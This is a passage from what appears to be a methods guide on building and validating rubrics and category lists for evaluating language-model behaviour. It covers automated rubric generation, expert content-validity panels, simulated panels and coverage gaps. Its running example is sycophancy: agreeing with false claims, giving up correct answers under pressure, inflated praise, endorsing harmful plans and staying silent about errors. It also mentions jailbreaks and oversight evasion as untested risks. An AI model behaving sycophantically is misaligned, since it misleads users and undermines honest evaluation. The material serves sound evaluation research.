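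"Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9%, while three quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04%, or about 123 conversations. Some of the rare values were the most useful for safety, because undesirable ones pointed to possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. The five headings alone would not have shown these values.

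Huang and colleagues narrowed the list further by removing values found in only one or a few conversations. Their focus on subjective conversations would also exclude many cases in which an assistant abandons a correct sum under pressure, the second facet of the sycophancy plan. Human reviewers found that the extracted values matched the conversation 98.8% of the time. This is good evidence that few labels were wrong, but it doesn't show how many values Claude overlooked. Claude was also describing Claude's own behavior, and might record giving in to a user as respect for the user's autonomy.

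### Finding where two models differ

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) looks for traits that tell two models apart. GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and proposes axes, such as a tone that runs from formal to friendly. The method keeps the axes that come up most often. Two cheaper models then judge which answer in each pair is higher on each axis. A pair scores 1 if the first model's answer is higher, −1 if the second's is and 0 for a tie. Each judge compares every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.

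Dunlap and colleagues first test whether the judges agree on an axis, and drop it if their chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) is below 0.2. This is much lower than Caban's threshold of 0.67 for exploratory work. They then test whether the axis separates the models, and drop it if its average score over all pairs (its separability) is within 0.05 of zero. They also measure whether the axes predict which answers people prefer, but don't use this to remove axes. They assume the axes will be predictive because the proposer's instructions ask for informative differences. The proposer then looks for new axes in the pairs that the existing ones failed to distinguish.

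One test used conversations that compared Llama 3 with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The axes a model proposed after reading the outputs identified which model had written an answer 80% of the time, compared with 72% for ten general axes that GPT-4o had listed in advance. The two sets predicted people's preferences about equally well. Reading the outputs therefore helped find differences between the models, but not differences that mattered more to users.

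An invented example shows what the separability test removes and how it differs from a minimum cluster size. Two models each answer the same 1,000 prompts. The developer clusters all 2,000 answers and discards clusters with fewer than 50 answers.

| Behaviour | Model A | Model B | Answers showing it | Clustering | Separability | Two-model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated praise | 30% | 10% | 400 | Keeps | 0.20 | Keeps |
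| Silence about errors | 20% | 20% | 400 | Keeps, if the summaries mention it | 0 | Drops |
| Endorsing harmful plans | 2% | 0% | 20 | Drops | 0.02 | Drops |

The comparison drops silence about errors because the models do it equally often, and both methods drop the endorsement of harmful plans because it is rare. Praise is the only facet that both methods are certain to keep, although the plan gives all three facets the same share.

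Dunlap and colleagues also compared VibeCheck's findings with those of people. In an earlier study, 200 annotators had compared answers from humans and ChatGPT and noted ten differences. VibeCheck found most of them, but missed that GPT may make up facts and that it interprets questions too literally. The researchers think this is probably a weakness of the proposer, which was itself a GPT model. It may also be that invented facts look true to any reader who doesn't check them. Repeating the test with a proposer from another model family would help distinguish these explanations.

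### Selecting, adding and pruning

Two systems from October 2026 try to correct these weaknesses by revising the first list. Rubricon, the system that Tkachenko and colleagues built, starts with five drafts and sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model. For each criterion *c*, it calculates

*e*(*c*) = share of the stronger model's answers that pass − share of the weaker model's answers that pass

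and keeps the draft with the highest average. It then adds criteria from the other drafts and from any requirement in the prompt that the rubric doesn't yet cover.

Rubricon next adds criteria for defects and omissions found in two test answers. The model writes a deliberately bad answer whose defects the rubric might miss, and a reviewer who sees only the task and the answer lists them. The model also writes an answer designed to meet every criterion, and a reviewer lists what is still missing. Finally, Rubricon deletes criteria for which *e*(*c*) is below −0.10, and any that, according to a model, a weak or evasive answer could meet.

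Tkachenko and colleagues tested the rubrics on four benchmarks that come with experts' rubrics. For each task, they ranked answers from eight other models under each rubric and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

| Rubric | Agreement with experts' rankings | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One draft by GPT-5.1 | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Best of five drafts | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| After adding from other drafts and the prompt | 0.362 | 24.6 |
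| After both probes | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| After pruning | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| After a second round | 0.428 | 32.3 |
| All five drafts merged | 0.402 | 103.2 |

The best rival method reached 0.393. Most of the first round's gain came from the probes, which produce faults that the sample answers may not contain. On RubricBench, a set of human preferences between pairs of answers, Rubricon matched people's choices 59.8% of the time and the next-best method 59.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

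The other system is ARTS-Hybrid, by Qian and colleagues. They call their approach mechanism-guided because they based it on experiments about what makes a rubric work. The system splits a general idea of quality into progressively narrower criteria. At each split, it rejects options that are vague, irrelevant or repetitive, then chooses among the rest based on how two judges apply them to six sample answers of varying quality. Finally, it checks the whole rubric for gaps.

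ARTS-Hybrid works first on the branches with the highest *I* × *γ*^*d*, where *I* is the model's importance score from 1 to 5, *d* is the depth in the tree and *γ* is a discount of at most 1. A facet with a low score therefore gets detailed criteria late, or not at all if the search stops early. On six sets of answer pairs, judges with ARTS-Hybrid rubrics chose the better answer 1.2 to 10.1 percentage points more often than judges without a rubric. On one set, a rubric written in a single step did slightly better.

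Both systems look for criteria that separate good answers from bad ones, which suits ranking and training better than auditing. In one of Rubricon's examples, a user asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough for a friend who has eaten peanuts and is struggling to breathe. Pruning removed a criterion that answers should not reassure the user that they can safely manage the situation at home. After this and other deletions, agreement with the physicians' ranking rose from 0.42 to 0.93. Some of the deleted criteria were ones that every sample answer had passed, and Tkachenko and colleagues think future answers are unlikely to fail them.

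That is reasonable when the aim is to rank competent answers. In an audit, though, a criterion that every sample answer passes may concern the worst possible failure. The final rubric in this case still offers some protection, because it requires answers to tell the user to call emergency services.

Pruning also assumes that stronger models behave better. Suppose the weaker model keeps a correct answer under pressure 55% of the time and the stronger model only 40%. The difference is −0.15, so Rubricon would delete the criterion because the stronger model is more sycophantic.

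It's hard to say how much newer models improve the categories, because these studies use different measures and none varies only the model that proposes them. A good procedure still matters with a capable model. When Tkachenko and colleagues let a GPT-5.1 agent build rubrics however it chose, its agreement with the experts averaged 0.32, lower than a single draft from their own prompt achieved, though stronger models than GPT-5.1 already existed by then. They expect better models to write better rubrics, but also expect the flaws in answers to become subtler.

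They recommend that human experts always review and improve the generated rubrics, which they say still takes far less time than writing them from scratch. For an audit, the experts should also see which criteria the system deleted and why. Otherwise the experts may never learn that the system proposed a test for a rare but serious failure.

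## Asking experts whether each category belongs

The developer now has eight model-proposed categories and a plan for measuring sycophancy. The plan excludes one of the categories, "warm tone", but one person wrote the plan and could be wrong. Test developers therefore ask a panel of experts to rate each item separately, which they can do before anyone scores an output. The psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed the best-known procedure in 1975 for tests used to select employees.

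### Choosing the panel

The panel needs to know both how language models behave and how to build a measure. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a panel of seven experts who had each published at least one peer-reviewed paper on value alignment or on developing scales. Three described themselves as experts in both subjects, and two said they were experts in neither. A publication record is therefore only a rough guide to expertise, and the developer should also ask candidates what they know.

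Panelists should have had no part in writing the list. *User Satisfaction With Assistive, Rehabilitation, and Training Technologies* (2026) used eight raters independent of the six experts who had helped develop its questionnaire. By contrast, the panel of eight in *The Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices of Healthy Eating Questionnaire* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) included two people who had already reviewed the draft's wording. With machine-written categories, this rule excludes anyone who wrote the prompt or edited the model's answer.

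Experts may also disagree with the people a test is for. In the healthy eating study, five of the 48 draft items failed when experts rated them, but 18 failed when 16 parents and adolescents did, even though the researchers had set a lower standard for this group. A developer who wants to measure candid advice could also ask a second panel, made up of people who use the assistant.

### What the raters see and answer

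Raters can't judge whether a category belongs without knowing what it is supposed to belong to. In *Development and validation of a questionnaire to assess environmental and lifestyle factors* (2026), each of the 15 experts received a letter explaining the research, a description of the questionnaire, the criteria for judging it, rating forms and the questionnaire itself. A packet for rating sycophancy categories should state what the scores are for, define sycophancy and list what the definition excludes. Each category should come with an example of an output that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't.

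It also helps to include some categories from other sources. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models*, had seven doctoral students rate test items written by GPT-4 alongside human-written items from an existing test, which provide a baseline for the ratings. The developer could also plant an irrelevant category, such as "uses correct spelling", to catch raters who approve everything.

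Raters judge whether each category is "essential", "useful but not essential" or "not necessary", then rate its relevance from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant). The form should also have room for comments and a question at the end about what is missing.

Experts should answer alone, before any discussion, and without asking a chatbot. Song, Moon and colleagues showed experts the items only during live video interviews, partly to discourage them from using AI tools (*Development and Validation of a Faculty Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Competency (FALCON-AI)*, 2026).

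### Lawshe's ratio

The answers to the first question give the *content validity ratio* (CVR) of each category:

CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

Here *n* is the number of raters who chose "essential" and *N* is the size of the panel. The ratio is 1 if everyone chose "essential", 0 if exactly half did and −1 if nobody did. "Useful but not essential" counts the same as "not necessary".

Any ratio above 0 means that a majority of raters voted "essential", but a small panel can easily produce a majority by chance. Lawshe therefore published a table of minimum ratios, which Ayre and Scally recalculated in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio* (2014). They assume each rater is equally likely to say "essential" or not, and find the smallest number of "essential" votes that would be reached by chance no more than 5% of the time.

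The probability that all five experts on a panel would say "essential" by chance is (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%. The probability that at least four would is 6/32, or 18.8%, which is far above the limit, so a panel of five must be unanimous. A panel of four could never approve anything, because even a unanimous vote has a 6.3% probability of happening by chance.

| Panel size | "Essential" votes needed | Minimum CVR | Probability by chance |
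|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 3.1% |
| 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 1.6% |
| 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 7 | 0.75 | 3.5% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.80 | 1.1% |
| 13 | 10 | 0.54 | 4.6% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.50 | 2.1% |

A panel of eight raters is better than one of seven because it allows one dissenter. Ayre and Scally also warn against a table that other researchers published in 2012. Its minimum values are too low because the researchers approximated the probabilities with a continuous curve without making the usual correction.

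The unanimity rule depends on treating the question as having two answers, but raters have three. If they picked at random, at least four of five would choose "essential" only 4.5% of the time, so four votes would be enough. Requiring all five makes more sense as a test of whether most experts of this kind would call the category essential.

Small panels also reject many good categories. If 80% of suitable experts would call a category essential, it would pass a panel of five 33% of the time, a panel of eight 50% of the time, and a panel of 20 about 80% of the time.

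### The sycophancy categories

Suppose the developer recruits eight raters, who give the following answers. The last two columns use the *item-level content validity index* (CVI), which is the share of raters who rated the category's relevance 3 or 4.

| Category | "Essential" votes | CVR | Rated relevant | Item-level CVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with false claims | 8 | 1.00 | 8 | 1.00 |
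| Giving up a correct answer | 8 | 1.00 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Inflated praise | 7 | 0.75 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Endorsing harmful plans | 7 | 0.75 | 7 | 0.88 |
| Matching opinions to identity | 7 | 0.75 | 7 | 0.88 |
| Excessive compliments | 4 | 0.00 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Flattering language | 3 | −0.25 | 7 | 0.88 |
| Warm tone | 5 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.63 |

Inflated praise got seven "essential" votes, so its CVR is (7 − 4) / 4 = 0.75 and it just passes. Warm tone got five, so its CVR is (5 − 4) / 4 = 0.25 and it fails, although most of the panel called it essential.

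The two measures give different results for excessive compliments and flattering language, and the CVI alone would have kept both categories. Both are clearly relevant to sycophancy, but raters who have already approved inflated praise may not think the rubric needs them.

The CVI has the opposite weakness of being easy to pass. In *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?* (2007), Polit, Beck and Owen prefer it to the alternatives because it is simple to calculate and understand, but note that it doesn't adjust for chance agreement. They correct it with a modified version of kappa:

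*κ* = (CVI − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that exactly this many raters would call the item relevant if each decided by coin toss. For warm tone, which five of the eight raters called relevant, *p* is 56/256, or 0.219, so kappa is (0.625 − 0.219) / (1 − 0.219) = 0.52. If seven of the eight call an item relevant, kappa is 0.87. *Design and psychometric properties of the Persian knowledge, attitude, and practice* (2026) follows the usual convention that a kappa above 0.74 is excellent.

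The modified kappa corrects only mildly for chance. Coin tosses would produce four votes out of eight on average, yet four votes still give a kappa of 0.31. Standard versions of kappa subtract the share of agreement expected by chance, which is half here. For warm tone, that would give (0.625 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, the same as its CVR. Lawshe's ratio therefore already corrects for chance more strongly than the modified kappa does.

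### What to do with a category that fails

The developer should set the cutoffs for keeping, revising or dropping a category before seeing the ratings. Mehriyan, Ahmadzadeh Tori and colleagues (2026), in *Translation and Psychometric Properties of the Persian Version*, kept items with a content validity index (CVI, the share of raters who call an item relevant) above 0.79, revised those from 0.70 to 0.79 and discarded the rest. On a panel of eight, this means keeping a category that at least seven raters call relevant, revising it at six and dropping it at five or fewer. A revised category should go back to the panel, since the old ratings apply to the old wording.

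Some items that miss the cut-off need individual judgment. Liu, Chen and colleagues had two items with a CVR of 0.5, or six "essential" votes out of eight. They removed one because another item covered similar content, but kept the other, on vegetables and skin health, because research supported it. A developer might similarly keep "endorsing harmful plans" if it narrowly missed the cut-off, because of the harm such endorsements could cause. The developer should publish such exceptions with the reasons, or the panel's vote will mean little.

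Warm tone is a simpler case because the plan excludes it. The comments would show whether the five raters in favour overlooked this exclusion or disagreed with it. If they disagreed, the developer should reconsider the plan.

Another way to resolve such a case is to ask judges to sort categories among several definitions. Colquitt, Sabey and colleagues (2019), in *Content Validation Guidelines*, describe a method from 1991 that calculates two figures:

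- the share of judges who match the item to the intended construct
- that share minus the share who chose the most popular wrong construct

Suppose 20 judges read definitions of sycophancy, friendliness and ignorance, and six assign warm tone to sycophancy while 13 assign it to friendliness. The share choosing sycophancy is 6 / 20 = 0.30, and subtracting the share choosing friendliness gives (6 − 13) / 20 = −0.35. The negative result means more judges associated warm tone with friendliness than with sycophancy. A relevance rating can't show this because raters consider only one construct.

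### How an average hides a bad category

Researchers often report a single CVI for a whole instrument. In *The content validity index* (2006), Polit and Beck found that researchers calculate it in two ways, often without making clear which one they used. One method averages the CVIs of the individual items. The other gives the share of items that every rater called relevant.

For the sycophancy list, the average is 7.25 / 8 = 0.91, above the 0.90 that researchers commonly treat as excellent. Only four of the eight categories had every rater's approval, so the second method gives 0.50. Someone who saw only the average wouldn't know that three of the eight raters considered warm tone irrelevant.

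In *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026), five professors judged whether survey questions matched the concepts they were meant to measure. Average agreement was 92.93%, but two questions had agreement of only 40% to 60%. The researchers removed those two, which raised the average to 94.00%. Because removing bad items barely changes the average, it is a poor way to find them, and the developer should report the ratings of every category.

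### Simulated expert panels

Prompting a language model to answer as an expert takes less time than recruiting one. A model prompted to answer as several experts forms a *simulated expert panel*. Early results were discouraging. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers to each of 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, while the experts agreed with one another 75% and 72% of the time. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field, or one question in 25. Models have since improved so much that these figures are mainly of historical interest.

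*Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco, 2025) tested something closer to a content panel. Ten psychology graduate students used Lawshe's three answers to match items from two personality questionnaires to five traits. The researchers then used five small language models to turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assigned each item to the trait whose other items had the most similar embeddings.

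The students correctly matched 82% or 84% of the items on the questionnaire that describes behaviour (the paper gives both figures), and the models matched 64% to 80%. On the other questionnaire, which uses short descriptions such as "talkative", the students matched 72% and the models 75% to 97.5%. The best result came from a model that other researchers had trained to predict how people's answers to personality items correlate.

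The comparison favours the models, because they could see which trait every other item belonged to. A developer with a new list of categories has no correct assignments to show them. Matching items to traits also doesn't show whether a model can tell an essential category from a merely useful one.

In *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder*, Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus analyse interviews with 24 patients. A team had already identified 12 themes in these interviews, and the researchers told each model to imitate the team's main interpreter, including her training and biases. Claude's themes covered seven of the 12, Gemini's five and GPT-4o's none. Each model also found one theme that the team had missed and later judged insightful.

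Four experts then scored each analysis from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, such as credibility and grounding in the interviews. The human analysis averaged 4.56, Gemini's 4.21, Claude's 3.68 and GPT-4o's 2.65. The difference between the human analysis and Gemini's was not statistically significant, but with only four raters this is weak evidence that they were equally good. Two of the raters had also written the human analysis, although the other two didn't know that any of the analyses came from a model. The differences between the models matter more for someone planning a simulated panel, because all three models had the same role and instructions but produced very different work.

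A newer test had better results. In *Stable Personas* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro rated signs of ADHD in written narratives using an established scale. On 20 narratives, their average ratings agreed almost perfectly with those of human experts (0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement), though the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.57 to 0.99). The sample was easy to rate because it deliberately included high, moderate and low levels of ADHD. The models also applied a scale that people had already validated, whereas a content panel has to judge the scale itself.

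Song and colleagues had four human experts on their content panel, one fewer than many earlier studies, and added ChatGPT 5.2 as a fifth rater. The average CVR across their items was 0.58, which they compared with a minimum of 0.49 that they attributed to Ayre and Scally. But Ayre and Scally's minimum for five raters is 1.00. An average of 0.58 means that slightly fewer than four of the five raters called a typical item essential. Four people can't meet the 5% standard even when they all agree, so any item that did meet it would have needed the model to rate it essential too.

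When Song and colleagues included the model's ratings, agreement rose slightly on clarity and relevance but fell from 0.85 to 0.81 on whether items were necessary. These figures don't show whether the model rejected the same items as the experts.

None of these studies compares a simulated panel with human experts on which categories belong in a rubric for language models. A developer could test this by having both panels rate 40 categories, including some irrelevant ones added on purpose. Overall agreement would be misleading, because if the experts approved 36 of the 40, a simulated panel that approved everything would agree with them 90% of the time. A better measure is the share of the experts' four rejections that the simulated panel also makes.

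### Why five personas are not five raters

A panel is more reliable than a single expert because different people's mistakes partly cancel out. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), experts rated simulated counselling sessions. For most qualities, the reliability of a single expert was only 0.20 to 0.26, but the estimated reliability of averaged ratings was 0.79 to 0.84. The figures for averaged ratings are approximate because different experts rated different sessions.

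Mistakes cancel out less when raters tend to make the same ones. Suppose that the errors of *n* raters all have variance *σ*² and that the correlation between any two raters' errors is *ρ*. The error in their average then has a variance of

(*σ*² / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For independent raters, *ρ* is 0 and the variance is *σ*² / *n*. The correlated panel is therefore only as good as a smaller panel of independent raters, whose size is

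*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If a developer prompts one model to answer as five different experts and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of raters is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2. Adding more personas hardly helps, since even a thousand would count as no more than 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 independent raters.

The 0.8 is only an illustration. To estimate the real figure, the developer needs to find where each persona is wrong, for example by comparing its ratings with a human panel's. Agreement among the personas isn't enough, because they may also agree when they are right.

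Correlated errors also invalidate Lawshe's table, which assumes that raters vote independently. Suppose all five personas copy a single coin toss 80% of the time, and otherwise each tosses its own coin. Their votes then have a correlation of 0.8. The probability that all five vote "essential" by chance is 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/32, or about 41%, compared with 3.1% for independent raters.

People also make correlated errors, especially if they have similar training or belong to the same professional network. With a correlation of 0.2, a panel of eight provides about as much information as 3.3 independent raters. The developer can reduce the correlation by recruiting from different fields and institutions. Giving a model a new job title may reduce it much less, because the model's training stays the same. Using models from several companies should help more, although they may still share some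 errors. Until someone has tested a simulated panel against people, the developer should count it as a single opinion and use it to find unclear wording before the experts see the list.

### What the ratings can't reveal

Experts rate only the categories already on the form. If the developer removes the three categories that failed Lawshe's test, the average CVI rises from 0.91 to 0.95, but the list still has no category for silence about errors. The developer knows about this gap from the plan, but someone who relied on the ratings alone would see only the higher score.

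Colquitt and colleagues likewise note that neither the sorting method nor another common way of judging items addresses content that the items miss. Asking raters an open question about missing content may help, but they tend to have few suggestions. When Liu, Chen and colleagues asked their eight experts what to add to the questionnaire, only one made a suggestion, which was bringing a lunchbox to school. The researchers decided that an item on home-prepared meals already covered it. The experts' ratings would look the same whether the questionnaire was complete or the experts had overlooked the same things as the people who wrote it.

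## Finding what the categories leave out

To find the gaps that a panel's ratings can't reveal, the developer has to compare the list with something outside it, such as the domain plan, a list other people wrote, behaviour the proposer never saw, or a second proposer's list. Each comparison finds different gaps, and none can prove that a list is complete.

### Mapping the categories onto the plan

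The quickest check is to write down which facet of the plan each category covers, then look for facets that no category covers. The eight sycophancy categories cover five of the six facets and leave out silence about errors.

When the set of questions is large, a model can do the mapping. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), the study of benchmark questions and the EU's AI Act that Caban cites, used the code of practice that accompanies the Act as its plan. The code lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities (behavioural tendencies) that developers of the most powerful models must evaluate. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each of 194,955 questions with the capabilities and propensities it tested. They chose Gemini from three models because it agreed best with experts on a sample of 597 questions, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82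 for propensities.

| Item in the code of practice | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | over 100,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | about 56,000 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication, self-improvement or self-modification | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |
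| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

The study covered only six benchmarks, although Caban describes the zeros as applying to the "entire public benchmark corpus". Prandi and colleagues picked the six mostly from those that large developers report using. They left out coding and mathematics tests as less relevant to safety. They also left out SecureBio, which they list as used by OpenAI and Anthropic, so part of the gap in biology may come from their selection. They acknowledge that developers commission other evaluations, often confidential, from outside groups.

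Gemini also made mistakes, finding only 76% of the capability labels that the experts had assigned in their sample of 597 questions. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would hold even with a good deal of error, which is plausible for benchmarks made up largely of exam questions and puzzles. But the sample can't confirm this. If hardly any benchmark questions concern evading oversight, the sample probably contains none, so it doesn't show whether Gemini would recognize one. A developer who relies on a model for the mapping can test this by adding a few questions about each facet to which the model assigned none, then checking whether the model labels them correctly.

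A facet that appears covered needs checking too. The study counts 9,502 benchmark questions as testing the processing of several kinds of data, such as images and sound. Most of these come from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and only describe things like diagrams in words. Similarly, the study counts 844 questions towards the risk of losing control of AI. All but 31 of these fall under misalignment with human intent, where most questions test knowledge of ethical theories. The developer should therefore read the categories under each facet instead of just counting them. For example, a category called "giving up a correct answer" might only test arithmetic.

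Mapping also can't reveal a facet that the plan lacks. If the developer had never thought of silence about errors, the plan would have had only five facets, and the proposed categories would have covered all of them.

### Measuring recall against a reference set

Comparing the proposed list with other people's lists can reveal categories it leaves out. *Recall* is the share of categories in a reference set that the proposed list matches. If experts wrote 20 categories and the proposed list matches 13, recall is 65%. The seven unmatched categories are more useful than the percentage, because the developer can read each one and decide whether it belongs.

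Recall depends on what counts as a match. For instance, Qian and colleagues' two judges gave recall figures ten percentage points apart for the same rubrics. Recall also treats the reference set as complete, so a good category missing from that set does not raise it. *ReLTEx* (2026) tests how well models restore concepts hidden from an existing taxonomy. Models may also propose valid concepts that the original taxonomy lacks, so the paper adds a human assessment of a sample of the proposals.

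*Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation* (2026) addresses this problem with two scores. Completeness measures how much of the experts' set of concepts the model's taxonomy covers, and novelty measures the sound items it contains that the experts didn't have. Adding the scores compares how many sound items each taxonomy contains. But the developer should keep them separate, because in the sum a new category can make up for a missing one.

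Some of that paper's tests use subjects with well-established lists, such as the chemical elements. A taxonomy that omits an element is wrong. Nobody has such a list for sycophancy, so a model with perfect recall against the experts' categories could still have overlooked a behaviour that the experts also overlooked.

### Losing a category after generating it

Low recall doesn't always mean the model failed to think of the missing categories. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) studied rubrics for due diligence, the checks that lawyers and advisers make before a deal. Each task comes with a set of documents, such as draft contracts and internal emails, and a rubric written by experienced practitioners. One criterion requires a memo to state that a contract's total value is $43.2 million. The researchers developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it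 on four others, which had 58 to 73 expert criteria each.

They had GPT-5.6 Sol search the documents in five ways:

1. propose criteria freely, in four separate runs
2. go through the contracts provision by provision and propose a check for each obligation
3. follow each company, person or other entity across documents and look for inconsistencies
4. start from stated facts and check that the finished work reflects them
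5. return to criteria it has already proposed and add missing details, such as amounts and dates

Removing duplicates left a pool of 336 to 478 candidates per task. The pools covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria on average. A rubric from a single request to the same model covered nearly as many on the vendor task (85% against 86%) but far fewer on a review of corporate governance (66% against 86%).

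A rubric with 400 criteria is too long to be practical, so the researchers ranked the candidates without looking at the experts' rubric. They used embeddings to score each candidate by its average similarity in meaning to its five nearest neighbours in the pool, assuming that a requirement the model proposes repeatedly is probably a real one. The top 60 candidates covered only 34.9% of the experts' criteria.

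For comparison, the researchers then used the experts' rubric to choose from the same pool, each time taking the candidate that covered the most remaining criteria. This is impossible in practice, where no such rubric exists, but it shows how much a better selection could recover.

| Candidates kept | Recall when ranked by similarity | Recall when chosen using the experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
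| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

The top 60 lacked 65.1% of the experts' criteria. Selection caused about four fifths of these omissions, because 52.7% of the experts' criteria were in the pool but ranked too low, and only 12.4% were missing from the pool.

The similarity score fails because it rewards repetition. If the model has written the same requirement in six slightly different ways, all six score highly, although five of them add nothing. A requirement it wrote only once scores poorly, even if no other candidate covers it. Two versions of pruning the pool with a model removed useful rare criteria and lowered the F1 score by about ten points. F1 combines recall with the share of candidates that match an expert criterion.

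The same thing could have happened to the sycophancy categories. Suppose the proposer drafted 40 candidates, including 15 on praise and one on silence about errors, then returned the eight it repeated most. The developer would see three categories for praise and none for silence, and might conclude that the model had never drafted one for silence. The developer should therefore map all 40 candidates onto the plan, including the discarded ones. When shortening the list, they can keep the best candidate for each facet before adding a second for any facet.

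If the pool has a gap, searching in a new way helps more than generating more candidates in the same way. Searching by contract provision raised recall by ten percentage points, following entities across documents by nine, and checking stated facts by six. Generating more candidates along the existing lines raised recall by at most 1.5 points in all and lowered the F1 score by seven points, because most of the additions were irrelevant. For sycophancy, the developer could ask the model to go through different kinds of user, such as students and patients, or different points in a conversation, instead of requesting another 50 categories.

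Some requirements cannot be found by searching the documents. On one development task, which the researchers graded more strictly, 20% of the requirements still missing depended on outside knowledge and another 15% concerned the finished work as a whole. An earlier check had also found that the software left out some tables when it converted documents to text, which hid an average of 6.3% of the material from the model. The developer should check what the proposer could read before attributing a gap to the proposer itself.

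The size of these effects is uncertain, partly because all four test tasks come from one professional field. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the candidates and decided which ones matched the experts' criteria, and no human checked its decisions. It considered up to six candidates for each expert criterion. If it wrongly accepted one candidate in 20, a criterion with six candidates and no real match would have a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of counting as covered. The five searches also shared 119 calculation templates that the researchers had derived from experts' rubrics for the development tasks, which may explain part of the searches' advantage over a single request. Still, the similarity ranking fell far short of the best available selection on all four tasks.

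### Sorting behaviour the proposer never saw

Examples of real behaviour can reveal gaps that the plan, the experts and the model all share. The developer collects transcripts, complaints or incident reports that the proposer has not seen, picks out the examples of sycophancy, and asks people to place each in a category or mark it "none of these". Testing the list on material that the proposer worked from would make it look more complete than it is.

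Suppose nine of 150 new examples fit none of the categories. Seven involve silence about errors, the gap the mapping had already shown. In the other two, the assistant helped a user blame a colleague for the user's own mistake. If "endorsing harmful plans" doesn't cover this, the plan may need another facet.

Even if all 150 examples had fitted the list, it could still lack rare types, as with the batches used to revise the plan. A type that makes up 2% of sycophantic examples has a 5% chance of not appearing among 150. For a type that makes up 0.1%, it would take about 3,000 examples to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

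That calculation assumes that the developer chose the number of examples in advance. In practice, people often keep testing until the results look good and then stop, which makes the assurance weaker than it seems. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next session will show a previously unseen kind of failure. The bound is valid throughout testing, so testers can stop at any time. In the paper's experiments, it held more than 95% of the time, even when one session contained several failures. But the bound covers how often new failures occur, not how serious they are, so a list of failures could meet a strict limit and still omit the most serious one.

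People also differ in how they sort examples. *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* had independent annotators apply taxonomies to software engineering texts. Their chance-corrected agreement averaged between 0.49 and 0.65 for taxonomies from different models and methods, and 0.59 for taxonomies written by people. So one person may put an example under "inflated praise" when another thinks it fits no category. People may also force awkward examples into the categories they are given, much as the students in the car experiment put too few failures under "all other problems". It is safer to have two people sort everything and to read whatever either of them marks as "none of these".

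What a developer finds also depends on the material they examine. Complaints are a poor way to discover that an assistant fails to point out errors in users' essays, because users who haven't noticed an error won't complain about it. People reading the transcripts may miss the error too. The developer can test for this problem by giving the assistant essays with known errors, but only after thinking of the problem. Incident reports are biased toward harm that people can see and trace to the assistant.

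### Estimating what nobody has found

The checks so far find particular gaps. Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen, which might also show how many facets remain to be found. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, biologists catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch a second group. The more tagged animals there are in the second group, the smaller the population must be. This is *capture-recapture*. If the first catch has *n*₁ animals, the second has *n*₂ and *m* animals are in both, the estimated population is

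*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose that one model lists 12 facets of a construct, another lists 10, and eight appear on both lists. The second model found eight of the first model's 12, or two thirds. If it finds two thirds of all facets, its 10 are two thirds of the total, so the total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The two lists together contain 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different facets, so by this estimate both lists miss one.

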